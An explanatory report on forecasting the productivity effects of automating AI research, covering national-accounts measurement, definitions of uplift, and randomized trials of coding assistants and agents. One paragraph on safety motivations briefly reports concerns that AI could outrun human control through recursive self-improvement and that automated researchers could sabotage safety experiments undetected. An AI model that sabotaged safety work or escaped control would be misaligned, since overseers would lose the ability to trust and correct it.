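# Forecasting the economic and productivity effects of automating research work inside technology companies

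## What does it mean to automate research work, and how is productivity measured?

Automating research work means giving AI systems tasks that scientists and engineers would otherwise do, such as writing the code for an experiment, watching it run and working out why it failed. The practice has gone furthest at the companies that develop AI. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announced that it now had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. AI agents are systems that carry out multi-step tasks on a computer with little or no human input. OpenAI's research staff already ran them for about three hours for every hour they worked themselves.

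Running time measures activity, but the economic question is how that activity affects productivity, the amount that a person, company or country produces from the resources it uses. This question is unusually hard to answer for research, partly because of the nature of the work.

### What research staff do

*Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, sorts research and development (R&D) at an AI company into six categories: deciding what to work on, designing ideas and specifications, building code and datasets, running the computations, analyzing the results, and communicating them.

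A researcher might suspect that a cleaner set of texts would make a language model better at arithmetic. The researcher argues for the idea at a planning meeting, decides what would count as a fair test, and writes one program to filter the texts and another to score the models. The researcher then starts two training runs, the long computations in which a model learns from data, one with the old texts and one with the new. Machines fail during the runs, and someone has to notice and restart them. After scoring the models, the researcher has to judge whether the difference is real or due to chance, write up the result, and persuade colleagues that the idea deserves a larger test.

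Epoch AI breaks the six categories into more than sixty tasks, because the usual source for such lists is too coarse. O\*NET, a database of about 1,000 American occupations, has an entry for computer research scientists that begins with the task "Analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", which could cover nearly anything they do. The finer list lets Epoch AI grade how much of each task AI does, from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement. The grades are Epoch AI's own judgments, which it calls quite subjective. The list also describes research as people do it now, and future AI systems might make progress in other ways.

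OpenAI describes a loop in which researchers design an improvement, write evaluations to judge it, build the infrastructure to test it at scale, catch bugs and unsafe behavior during training, and merge the ideas that work into a main training run. These tasks depend on one another, so a failure in any of them can hold up the whole loop. OpenAI also calls every member of its research organization a "researcher", including people who build infrastructure or manage projects, so its figures for "researchers" cover a good deal of engineering.

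### What an agent does with a task

If a researcher asks a chatbot why an experiment crashed, it suggests likely causes. An agent with access to the right computers can open the log files, find the error, edit the program and run it again, repeating this until the program works or the agent stops. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) defines agentic tools as systems that take on a task of several steps from a user and carry it out by using outside tools, inspecting files, executing commands, and creating or changing documents and code. OpenAI staff and paid academic contractors wrote the study, which covers users of Codex, the agent OpenAI first released in April 2025. According to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026), an agent can work alone for minutes or hours.

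The categories of chatbot and agent overlap. Johnston and colleagues found that in one week of June 2026, 60.3 percent of Codex turns and 21.9 percent of ChatGPT turns called at least one external tool.

An agent also changes the job of the person who uses it. More than a tenth of Codex users run three or more agents at once at some point each week. People who work this way spend less time typing code and more time assigning work, checking it and sending it back. At OpenAI, people still set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

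### Two measures of productivity

Economists use two main measures of productivity, and a company can improve one without improving the other. Labor productivity is output per hour worked. Total factor productivity is output per unit of labor and capital combined, where capital means machines, buildings, software and other assets used in production.

In *What's the difference between Labor Productivity and Total Factor Productivity?*, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) explains the difference by comparing two companies that dig trenches. Alice's company employs ten people, who dig a mile of trench a day by hand. Bob's company digs a mile a day with two people and an excavator. Bob uses a fifth of the labor for the same output, so his labor productivity is five times Alice's.

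But Bob's excavator costs as much as eight more employees would. Counting that cost, Alice and Bob use the same total inputs to dig the same length of trench, so their total factor productivity is the same. Carlos has two employees and an excavator like Bob's, but he digs a mile and a half. His total factor productivity is one and a half times theirs, perhaps because he schedules the work better or has trained his drivers well.

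AI agents, like excavators, can raise labor productivity without raising total factor productivity. If a company halves its programmers' hours, keeps its output constant and spends all the savings on computing, its labor productivity doubles but its total factor productivity stays the same. AI companies' reports of faster engineers usually leave out the cost of computing, so they are closer to measuring labor productivity than total factor productivity.

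For a whole economy, statisticians cannot inspect the trenches one by one. BLS starts from an equation that the economist Robert Solow introduced:

Q = A × f(K, L)

Q is output, K is capital, L is labor, and f is the rule by which capital and labor combine. Statisticians can measure Q, K and L. They cannot observe A directly, so they calculate how much output should have grown given the growth in capital and labor, and attribute the rest of the growth to A. This remainder is called growth in total factor productivity. New technology raises it, but so do better management, economies of scale and the movement of resources from weaker firms to stronger ones. Errors in measuring output or inputs also affect it. US labor productivity has risen by just over 2 percent a year since 1947, which is a rough guide to how large a gain must be to show up in national statistics.

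### Why research is hard to measure

Research output is harder to measure than the length of a trench because research produces knowledge, which has no natural unit. Ten failed experiments may teach more than one successful one, and the benefit may come years later or go to another company. Most of the knowledge is also never sold. A laboratory that finds a better way to train a model normally uses the method itself, so the discovery has no market price from which to estimate its value.

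National accounts, the statistics governments use to calculate gross domestic product (GDP), count research as investment, like the purchase of a machine. They value most of it at what it cost to carry out.

The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles US GDP, began counting companies' research spending as investment in 2013. Before then, it deducted this spending from a company's sales along with other running costs. *The Evolving Treatment of R&D in the U.S. National Economic Accounts* (2020) explains that BEA made the change because research adds to a stock of knowledge that yields new products and processes long afterward, which makes it more like capital than like electricity or rent. BEA had made the same change for software in 1999.

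*Measuring R&D in the National Economic Accounting System* (Crawford, Lee and colleagues, 2014) explains that the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) uses market prices to value research that one organization buys from another, and production costs to value research that a company does for its own use. BEA also uses production costs to value software that companies write for themselves. It multiplies the number of programmers and systems analysts by their wages, then halves the result because it assumes they spend only about half their time on new or improved software. It then adds the costs of benefits, purchased inputs and the use of equipment (BEA, *Private Fixed Investment*, 2019).

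Suppose a laboratory spends $10 million a year on research and makes ten useful discoveries in the first year and, with the help of agents, twenty in the second. Its research enters GDP as $10 million of investment in both years. If it had instead used the agents to make ten discoveries at half the cost, its recorded investment would have fallen to $5 million.

Correcting for inflation does not solve the problem. To compare the real quantity of trench dug in two years, we divide spending by the price per mile. Research has no such price, so BEA builds a price index from wages, materials, depreciation and other costs, with an adjustment for productivity. BEA's *Gross Domestic Product* (2026) shows that index rising 3.7 percent, from 119.4 in 2024 to 123.8 in 2025. For private research alone, BEA's *Gross Private Domestic Investment* (2026) shows an increase at an annual rate of 5.4 percent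 in the first quarter of 2026. Officially, then, research became more expensive while laboratories were adopting agents. This is weak evidence about agents either way, because the index covers all R&D, including drug development, and is based on the cost of research rather than its findings.

The use of AI tools is just as hard to see. *Concepts and Challenges of Measuring Production of Artificial Intelligence* (Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak, 2025) describes a software company that pays $25 for three months' use of an AI code generator and sells the program it writes for $100. GDP counts value added, which is a company's output minus the goods and services it bought to produce it. The software company therefore contributes $75 and the AI provider $25, for a total of $100. If the tool saved the programmers weeks of work, the benefit should appear in the software company's operating surplus,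 which is roughly its profit, but nobody can separate it from the effects of a good sales team or a customer willing to pay more.

The 2025 edition of the international standard for national accounts makes AI a distinct type of asset, although Coyle and Poquiz (2025), in *Making AI Count*, point out that valuing the investment and its output remains difficult. The new standard also recommends counting as capital the data that companies collect for their own use, and BEA's *Reclassifying Own-Account Data as a Capital Asset* presents experimental US estimates. Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Where is AI in GDP statistics?*, want agencies to build a separate supplementary account for AI. Their preliminary estimates are that the AI sector produced about $250 billion of US GDP in 2025 and that its quality-adjusted output grew by more than 2,000 percent a year. That growth rate depends heavily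 on the method of adjusting for quality, and official statistics have no agreed method for AI.

### From a faster task to a faster-growing economy

A claim that AI speeds up research may mean that a task takes less time, a worker achieves more, a firm delivers more, research advances faster, or an economy grows faster. Each of these gains can lead to the next, but the size of the gain changes from one level to another.

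A task fills only part of a week. If coding takes 40 percent of an engineer's hours and an agent doubles its speed, the week's work takes 80 percent of the time it used to, and the engineer's output can rise by a quarter. It can rise by more if the engineer keeps several agents busy at once or takes on work that was previously out of reach. (Researchers call the factor by which AI raises what someone achieves "uplift", and they define it in several ways that give different numbers.)

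A firm gains less than its workers do if their output has to wait for someone to review, test or approve it. Johnston and colleagues cite research by Demirer and colleagues (2026) in which large gains on tasks only partly carry over to final output, because people later in the process remain a bottleneck. Demirer and colleagues also found that the gains are largest where AI can carry out an unbroken chain of steps, so a firm that reorganizes its work around agents may gain more than one that gives each employee a faster tool.

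Producing more code and running more experiments does not speed up research proportionally, because research also needs computing capacity to test ideas. *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* notes that speeding up AI research labor fivefold would not necessarily make the research go five times faster. But AI research can produce better AI, which then speeds up the next round of research.

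Finally, a discovery adds to national growth only as other businesses use it, which can take years of retraining and reorganization. The eventual gain may still be far larger than what the discoverer earns, since any number of firms can use the same idea at once.

People want these numbers for different reasons, so they care about different parts of the chain. Companies have to decide how much to spend on agents and which staff to hire. Investors want to know whether that spending will bring in revenue. Governments care about jobs and growth. Arora (2026), the BEA's director, lists AI's effect on workers, productivity and the economy as one of the three broad AI measurement problems statistical agencies now face.

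Safety researchers watch the pace of research because progress might accelerate if AI systems do more of the work of building their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. In the scenario that Fortune (2026) reports, AI then outruns people's ability to control it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* adds that automated researchers could sabotage safety experiments undetected, and that a company that needs few human researchers has fewer people who could object to what it does. Data on the pace of research would also help companies and governments decide when automation has gone far enough to call for new safeguards. OpenAI, which is trying to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, says that it does not yet know how to reach full self-improvement safely, and that governments should require it and other companies to publicly track their progress toward it.

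## What does a claimed speedup of two or four times mean?

Companies tend to describe the effect of AI on their research with a single multiple. In March 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, polled 130 of its research staff about its new model, Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with the model as without any AI, though the company expects the true gain was somewhat lower. In April, *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety organization Redwood Research, questioned what the figure measured. Redwood guessed with low confidence that AI was helping Anthropic about as much as if its staff worked 1.55 times faster.

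Some of that gap may be real disagreement, but some may come from differing definitions. The same help from AI can count as a speedup of 1.3 times or 3 times, depending on which quantities are compared.

### The main definitions

METR (2026), a research organization that evaluates AI systems, distinguishes "old tasks", which a person would do on a typical day without AI, from "new tasks", which the person chooses once AI is available. New tasks include any work that people still do by hand. METR defines the first three measures below, and Redwood Research defines the other three.

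| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Speed uplift on old tasks | The time the old tasks take without AI, divided by the time they take with it |
| Speed uplift on new tasks | The time the new tasks would take without AI, divided by the time they take with it |
| Value uplift | The value of what a worker produces with AI, divided by the value of what the same worker would produce in the same hours without it |
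| Serial labor acceleration | The factor by which staff without AI would have to work faster at everything, including meetings and thinking, to be as useful as they are with AI |
| Parallel labor acceleration | The factor by which a company would have to multiply its staff, adding people with similar skills and knowledge but no AI, to get the same benefit |
| Share of work done by AI | The part of some total, such as lines of code, that AI produces |

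Redwood Research also describes "current work acceleration", which is how much more slowly a company would have done last week's work without AI. This is speed uplift on new tasks, applied to a whole company.

### One researcher's week

Suppose a researcher works 40 hours a week and, without AI, does ten analyses that take four hours each. The team needs all ten but no more. It would also like some dashboards, which are interactive pages for browsing results, but each takes five hours and the researcher has no time left.

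With AI, an analysis takes 3.2 hours and a dashboard takes half an hour. The researcher now spends 32 hours on the ten analyses and the other eight hours building sixteen dashboards.

| | Hours each without AI | Hours each with AI | Number without AI | Number with AI | Value of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyses | 4 | 3.2 | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| Dashboards | 5 | 0.5 | 0 | 16 | 20 |

The old tasks took 40 hours and now take 32, so speed uplift on old tasks is 40 ÷ 32 = 1.25.

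Without AI, the new week's work would have taken 120 hours, 40 for the analyses and 80 for the dashboards. With AI it took 40 hours, so the speed uplift on new tasks is 120 ÷ 40 = 3.

The analyses are worth 1,000 in either week, and the dashboards add 320. Value uplift is 1,320 ÷ 1,000 = 1.32.

A researcher who says "this week's work would have taken me three weeks without AI" is telling the truth, but the team has gained about a third more value. Most of the difference comes from task substitution, in which people shift their effort to tasks that AI has made quick and that they would otherwise not have done. In a METR survey, technical workers also reported larger gains in speed than in value.

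METR's researchers call an extreme case a "Cadillac task", one that a person takes on only because AI has made it so much faster and that adds much less value than the time saved would suggest. In *Formal Uplift*, Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) describe how one of them began building personal apps when Claude could produce a working one from a single request. Each app took minutes and would once have taken months, but the author had hardly built any before, which suggests that they were never worth much.

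New tasks can still be valuable. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes to Anthropic's software that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the fixes would have taken a person four years. Anthropic lists them among the work that would not otherwise have happened, so the company presumably did not think they were worth four years of an engineer's time. They could still be worth several months of it, which would easily justify a short project.

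### Why value usually lies between the two speeds

METR illustrates the usual ordering with an engineer who divides an eight-hour day equally between writing documents and writing pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program. Each document or pull request takes an hour, so the engineer finishes four of each. AI then halves the time a pull request takes. The engineer still spends four hours on each kind of work, but finishes four documents and eight pull requests.

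With AI, the old day's work would take six hours instead of eight, a speed uplift of 1.33. The new day's work, which takes eight hours with AI, would have taken twelve without it, a speed uplift of 1.5.

With AI, the engineer could have kept the old mix and done a third more of everything. If the engineer chose the new mix because it was better, value must have risen by at least a third. Without AI, the engineer could have spent the eight hours doing two-thirds of the new day's work, about 2.7 documents and 5.3 pull requests, but preferred four of each. Four of each must therefore be worth at least two-thirds of the new day's output, so the value uplift is at most 1.5.

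The exact value uplift depends on how well pull requests can substitute for documents. If value is the square root of the product of the number of documents and the number of pull requests, value uplift is 1.41. The range widens as AI's effect becomes more uneven. In another of METR's examples, AI cuts the time for a pull request from five hours to one, while a document still takes one hour. Speed uplift is 1.67 on old tasks and 3 on new ones, and value uplift is 2.24.

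Economists meet the same problem when they measure the cost of living. After some prices fall, a statistician can compare the old and new cost of the goods that people used to buy, or of the goods that they buy now. The old basket understates the benefit because it leaves out people's switch to whatever became cheaper. The new basket overstates it, because it includes goods that people would not have bought at the old prices. For AI, the price of a task is the time it takes:

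Speed uplift on old tasks = Σ t₀x₀ ÷ Σ t₁x₀

Speed uplift on new tasks = Σ t₀x₁ ÷ Σ t₁x₁

Here t is the time each task takes, x is how many of each task the person does, and 0 and 1 stand for before and after AI. These are the reciprocals of the Laspeyres (old-basket) and Paasche (new-basket) price indices. The true figure lies between them, a result METR traces to 1924 work by the economist Konüs.

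Cunningham (2026), in *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory*, gives an extreme case in which someone invents a way to turn lead into gold and the price of gold falls by 99 percent. A household that used to buy no gold gains nothing if the gain is measured by its old basket of purchases. Suppose it now spends 1 percent of its income on things made of gold. Those things would have cost its whole income at the old price, so the household is almost twice as rich measured by its new basket, even though it has only replaced some steel and bronze with gold.

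The choice of weights matters just as much when someone estimates productivity from records of how people spend their time. Suppose AI makes certain tasks five times faster, and those tasks take up 10 percent of working time. If people do not change how they divide their time, Cunningham's formula gives a 17.5 percent rise in output. If they shift toward the faster tasks fairly readily (an elasticity of substitution of 2), output rises 40 percent if the 10 percent share was measured before AI, but only 8.7 percent if it was measured afterward. In the second case, the tasks took only about 2 percent of working time before AI, so there was much less work to speed up.

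### When the ordering fails

The argument for the ordering assumes that people know how much AI helps with each task and choose the most valuable mix, but they may not. If nobody opens the researcher's sixteen dashboards, value uplift is 1, even though the old tasks go 1.25 times faster. METR notes that people choose tasks by how much they think AI helps, and may also be practicing with a tool they expect to need later. These effects could even make speed uplift smaller on new tasks than on old ones.

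Value can also rise by more than either measure of speed. Suppose the researcher hears of a competition that closes in a week. An entry takes 80 hours without AI and 40 with it, and is worth five times an ordinary week's work. Without AI, the researcher could finish only half an entry, which is worth nothing, so they would do an ordinary week's work instead. Speed uplift on the entry is therefore 2, but value uplift is 5. METR's survey report includes cases where AI makes more valuable tasks possible among the things that measures of speed miss.

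Broad categories of work cause a different error by hiding task substitution. Tamkin and McCrory (2025) estimate that Claude raises productivity across the economy by about 17 percent. They found that people regularly used Claude for about 11 percent of tasks, weighted by wages, and that it cut the time for those tasks by 80 percent. The tasks came from the O\*NET database, so the estimate uses old weights and ought to be too low. METR thinks it is probably too high because the categories are so broad. One O\*NET task, for example, covers writing reports, memos, letters and invoices. If people use Claude only for the memos it can write quickly, and write more of them as a result, the time saved on those memos does not apply to everything else in the category.

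Researchers can keep task substitution out of an experiment by giving everyone the same task. In the pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a model-training program run faster, and METR randomly assigned them one of two Claude models. People with the newer Fable 5 were 1.8 times faster, needing about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. The pilot had no group working without AI, so this figure measures only the gain from using a better model. A fixed task also cannot show which tasks people would have chosen. Some developers in an earlier METR study said they picked tasks that suited their agents, so METR (2026) warned that the differences in time might not represent differences in value.

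### Faster staff and more staff

Whether serial labor acceleration equals value uplift depends on what faster staff would do with their extra time. To match the week with AI, the researcher in the example would have to produce another 320 of value without it. If more work as valuable as the analyses were available, at 25 an hour, this would take another 12.8 hours' worth of work, and serial labor acceleration would be 52.8 ÷ 40 = 1.32, the same as value uplift. If only dashboards were left, at five hours each, it would take another 80 hours' worth, and serial labor acceleration would be 120 ÷ 40 = 3.

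Cunningham and Whitfill prove that the two ways of calculating the gain agree if doubling everything a worker produces always doubles its value. The example breaks this rule because an eleventh analysis is worthless. The rule probably fits a large research company better than it fits one person with a fixed quota, because the company has a long list of promising ideas.

Making researchers faster is worth more than adding proportionally more of them. A researcher working at ten times normal speed could do the jobs of ten ordinary researchers one after another, and would finish some projects sooner than the ten could together. If a project has ten steps that each take an ordinary researcher a day and depend on the result of the step before, the fast researcher finishes in one day. Ten ordinary researchers still need ten days, because they can't work on the steps at the same time.

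The ten could work on ten projects at once, but they may repeat one another's work. The economist Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that a second copy of the same paper has almost no value. Staff also have to divide up the work, learn from one another's results and fit the pieces together. Trammell expects AI researchers to be easier to coordinate than people, since new copies of a model can start with the same knowledge and share everything they write. But copies of one model tend to share its biases, so a hundred of them may explore fewer ideas than a hundred people would.

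Forecasters often express the penalty as an exponent λ between 0 and 1, so that N times the staff gets as much done as the original staff working N^λ times faster. Nobody knows the right value for AI research. If λ were 0.5, ten times the staff would get as much done as the original staff working about 3.2 times faster, and a company would need a hundred times the staff to match a tenfold increase in speed. With the same λ, a company could describe the same help from AI as "like working twice as fast" or "like having four times the staff".

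### Why 90 percent of the code does not mean ten times the output

The share of code that AI writes is easy to measure, but it is hard to estimate productivity gains from it. In MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, links that share to a roughly tenfold rise in team productivity. By simple arithmetic, people who write only one line in ten would seem able to produce ten times as many lines.

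Most engineers do more than write code. Suppose an engineer spends 20 hours of a 40-hour week writing 1,000 lines, and AI takes over 900 of them. The other 100 lines take two hours. If the AI's lines needed no attention, the week's work would still take 22 hours, a speed uplift of 1.8. If the engineer spends six hours instructing the AI and checking its code, the work takes 28 hours and the speed uplift falls to 1.4. Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck at the company.

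AI may also add code without replacing any. If the engineer still writes 1,000 lines by hand and AI writes another 9,000 for tools that nobody would otherwise have built, AI's share is again 90 percent, but the gain is only the value of those tools.

The share also depends on which code counts. In October 2025, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* estimated that AI wrote about half of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared programs. Counting scripts that people run once and discard would have brought the share closer to 90 percent. Redwood Research guessed that even if AI did write 90 percent of the code, engineers would be less than twice as productive, because AI lets people generate so much very low-value code. By May 2026, Anthropic put Claude's share of merged code at more than 80 percent.

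The total amount of code is more informative. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as many lines a day as in 2024, which the company calls "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true gain. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to work out the serial labor acceleration that this implies. Kwa assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding, that AI does not help with the other half, and that a line of code is worth as much as before. In the simplest model

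U = M^β

where M is the increase in code, β is the share of time that people spent coding before AI, and U is the serial labor acceleration. Eight to the power of one half is 2.83.

This estimate depends little on how well code can substitute for other research work. If it substitutes poorly, researchers move their time to other tasks once coding becomes fast. They might then spend only 17 percent of their time coding, and AI would have to make coding 23 times faster for them to produce eight times as much code. If code substitutes well, they might spend 83 percent of their time coding, and a speedup of 4.8 times would be enough. The estimate is 2.75 in the first case and 2.91 in the second.

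The value of a line of code matters much more. If AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, Kwa's estimate falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI also tends to use more lines for the same job. In a METR trial in early 2025, ten developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Correcting for a figure near the middle of that range lowers the estimate to about 2. On the other hand, AI probably helps with work other than coding. If it made that work 1.3 times faster, the simple model would give 3.2 instead of 2.83.

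Kwa estimates the effect of coding agents alone at about 2.5 times. Nate Rush, Kwa's colleague at METR, thinks a twofold gain is plausible but objects to concluding so much from one metric. Rush notes that if AI's code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the real increase in code is closer to 2.5 times than to eight. With that figure, Kwa's simple model gives a serial labor acceleration of about 1.6, close to Redwood Research's guess.

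## What have controlled experiments found?

Kwa and Rush could only guess what Anthropic's engineers would have produced without AI. In a randomized trial, researchers can measure output without AI by randomly assigning people to work with or without it, so the two groups should differ only in their tools and in luck. They then compare the groups' results and report a confidence interval, a range of effects that fit the data reasonably well. If the range includes zero, luck alone could explain the difference.

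### Randomizing people or tasks

When researchers randomize people, each participant works either with AI or without it for the whole trial. Programmers vary widely in speed. Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) gave 96 Google engineers the same task in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, and the time they spent on it ranged from under five minutes to about four and a half hours. A few unusually fast people in one group can hide the effect of AI, so these trials need many participants to detect a modest gain.

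If researchers randomize tasks, each participant lists the tasks they plan to do, and a coin flip decides whether they may use AI for each one. Each person does some tasks with AI allowed and others without it, so researchers can compare people with themselves and may need only a small group. But participants have to agree to do about half of their listed tasks without AI.

### Early trials, 2022 to 2024

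The early trials mostly tested tools that suggest the next lines of code as a programmer types. For *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues hired 95 freelancers in May and June 2022 to write a simple web server. Those with GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, took 71 minutes on average, and the others took 161. That is 55.8 percent less time, or a speed uplift of 2.3. The confidence interval for the time saved ran from 21 to 89 percent, so the true speed uplift could have been anywhere from 1.3 to 9.

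The 55.8 percent figure became the most repeated productivity number in the literature that *Vibe Coding* (2026) reviews, and every later study of a broader population found a smaller gain. The task was unusually favorable to AI because it was short and self-contained, participants could use automatic tests to check whether they had finished, and the models' training data probably included many similar programs.

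*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combines three randomized trials of Copilot, run by Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer. The trials covered 4,867 developers doing their ordinary jobs, and each company chose at random which developers got Copilot first. Developers who used it completed 26 percent more pull requests a week, with a confidence interval of roughly 6 to 46 percent. The estimates were 27 percent at Microsoft, 18 percent at Accenture and 54 percent at the manufacturer, but only Microsoft's was clearly above zero.

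Many developers ignored the offer of Copilot. At Microsoft, only 8.5 percent of those invited signed up in the first two weeks, and two reminders months later raised this to 42.5 percent. Cui and colleagues therefore estimated the gain per user by dividing the difference in output between the groups by the difference in their shares of Copilot users. If the invited group finishes 10 percent more work and its share of users is 40 percentage points higher, the gain per user is 25 percent. This scaling also magnifies the noise. Microsoft ended its trial early, in April 2023, because developers in the comparison group were asking for Copilot too.

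In a trial in the summer of 2024, Google tested three AI features of its own code editor. Engineers had to extend an existing program so that it recorded messages in Google's storage system. They averaged 96 minutes with AI and 114 without. After adjusting for differences such as seniority, Paradis and colleagues estimated that AI cut the time by 21 percent, making engineers 1.27 times as fast. The interval around that estimate ran from 40 percent less time to 3 percent more.

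### METR's trial of early 2025

Between February and June 2025, METR tested more capable tools on more realistic work. Sixteen programmers took part, all regular contributors to open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. They had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code.

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) asked each developer to list real bugs and features they wanted to work on, and to forecast how long each would take with and without AI. They then decided at random whether the developer could use AI. Fixing the tasks first matters because in a trial that counts pull requests, smaller pull requests can look like more work.

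When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none. Most used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in chat model and agent. They recorded their screens, reported their own hours, and sent finished work to the project's usual reviewers. METR paid them $150 an hour.

They completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. The tasks with AI took 19 percent longer, with an interval of 2 to 39 percent longer. (The raw difference was 34 percent, but by chance the tasks with AI were slightly harder, and the researchers corrected for this using the developers' own forecasts.)

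| | Change in time with AI | Speed uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% | 1.64 |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | −38% | 1.61 |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | −24% | 1.32 |
| Developers' estimate after the trial | −20% | 1.25 |
| Measured | +19% | 0.84 |

The developers predicted reasonably well which tasks would take a long time. The correlation between forecast and actual times was 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without. But they were wrong about AI's effect on those times, and their estimates of it changed little after weeks of experience.

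Workers sometimes underestimate how much AI helps them. The freelancers in the 2022 Copilot trial guessed that it raised their productivity by 35 percent, which was too low. Subtracting a standard amount from workers' estimates therefore can't reliably correct them. Optimism is more common across the literature, though. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund, 2026) reviewed studies of AI coding assistants and found 187 different indicators of productivity and related outcomes. Results based on developers' perceptions were positive more often than objective measurements were.

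### Why were the developers slower?

Becker and colleagues labeled what developers were doing in 74 of the screen recordings. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting, checking the AI's output and doing nothing visible. Checking and cleaning up that output took 9 percent of their time, and waiting took 4 percent. They accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to the AI's code.

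The researchers considered 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI, which may have led them to use it where it did not help. They also knew their projects so well that AI could add little, and they slowed down more on the tasks they knew best. The projects were large and complicated, the AI was unreliable, and it lacked regular contributors' unwritten knowledge of their project's practices.

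The evidence went against six explanations, including an unfamiliar editor, cheating and outdated models. It was unclear for the other ten. For example, developers wrote 47 percent more lines of code per forecast hour when they could use AI, so they may have been doing larger versions of the same tasks. Some also said working with AI took less effort, so they may have accepted a slower pace.

Only 44 percent of the developers had used Cursor before, and critics objected that most were still learning it. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Cursor makes developers less effective?* reports that the one developer with more than 50 hours of earlier experience was 38 percent faster with AI, and quotes the programmer Simon Willison, who thought the trial mainly demonstrated a learning curve. But one developer is weak evidence, and those with some earlier Cursor experience slowed down about as much as the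 rest. The researchers also saw no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use.

The results from these developers are harder to generalize to other people and other work. A programmer starting a small project or new to a team has much more to gain from AI than one with five years' experience of the code. The tasks averaged two hours and involved only programming. Becker and colleagues warned that their result did not mean AI was useless elsewhere, or that later models would fail to help in the same setting.

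### Why METR distrusted its follow-up

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new recruits, who came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer projects. The developers worked on more than 800 tasks, and METR reported the results in February 2026.

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original group, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
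| Ten from the original group, late 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New recruits, late 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The new estimates correspond to speed uplifts of 1.22 and 1.04, but both intervals include no effect. METR considered the results unreliable, mainly because the people and tasks that AI helps most were missing.

More developers than before refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. People who expect a lot from AI are the most likely to refuse, so their absence makes the average gain look too small. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which made refusing easier.

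Between 30 and 50 percent of the developers who did take part said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to risk doing them by hand. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 without it. This again makes the gain look too small. Suppose AI saves 10 percent of the time on half of a developer's work and 60 percent on the other half. The true saving is 35 percent, but if the developer submits only the first half, the trial will measure 10 percent.

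Some developers also failed to finish tasks they were randomly assigned to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If developers gave up on the tasks that were slowest by hand, the completed tasks make work without AI look faster than it is, which again understates the gain from AI.

The bias from running several agents at once could be in either direction. Developers often worked on something else while an agent ran, and then had trouble saying how long the task had taken. Counting the whole wait would make AI look too slow, while forgetting the minutes spent returning to the task and checking the result would make it look too fast. The quality of the work also differed. The trial understates the benefit of AI if people wrote more tests and documentation when they had it, but overstates the benefit if they accepted worse code.

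METR concluded that its estimates were probably a lower bound on the true speedup, and that developers were likely gaining more from AI in early 2026 than a year before. It called the data "only very weak evidence" for the size of that increase.

The blogger TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, used METR's published data to estimate how much the missing tasks might matter. AI made developers about 6 percent faster over the whole sample, 12 percent faster on tasks where they had expected to save at least an hour, and 25 percent faster in the case of the developer who gained most. Assuming that half of the developers and tasks were missing, and that the missing ones resembled those at the high end of the sample, TFD estimated an overall speedup of 20 percent.

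TFD uses assumptions that deliberately favor AI and does not present the result as a best guess. The result could still be too low because the missing tasks may not resemble any in the sample. For example, a missing task that takes two hours with AI and 20 without it would have a speed uplift of 10.

### What happened when companies adopted agents

When people are unwilling to work without AI, researchers can use naturally occurring comparisons instead. These quasi-experiments can cover far more people than a trial. Their weakness is that people who choose to use a tool may differ from those who do not.

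In early 2026, Microsoft's engineers began widely using two coding agents, Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, studied active engineers who used either one in the week of January 5. To estimate these engineers' output without the agents, they fitted a statistical model to the previous 15 months, using the output of colleagues who never used the agents. Over the next four months, the agent users merged 24 percent more pull requests than the model predicted, with an interval of 14.5 to 33.7 percent. As a check, they repeated the analysis as if the agents had arrived in October 2025 and found no jump.

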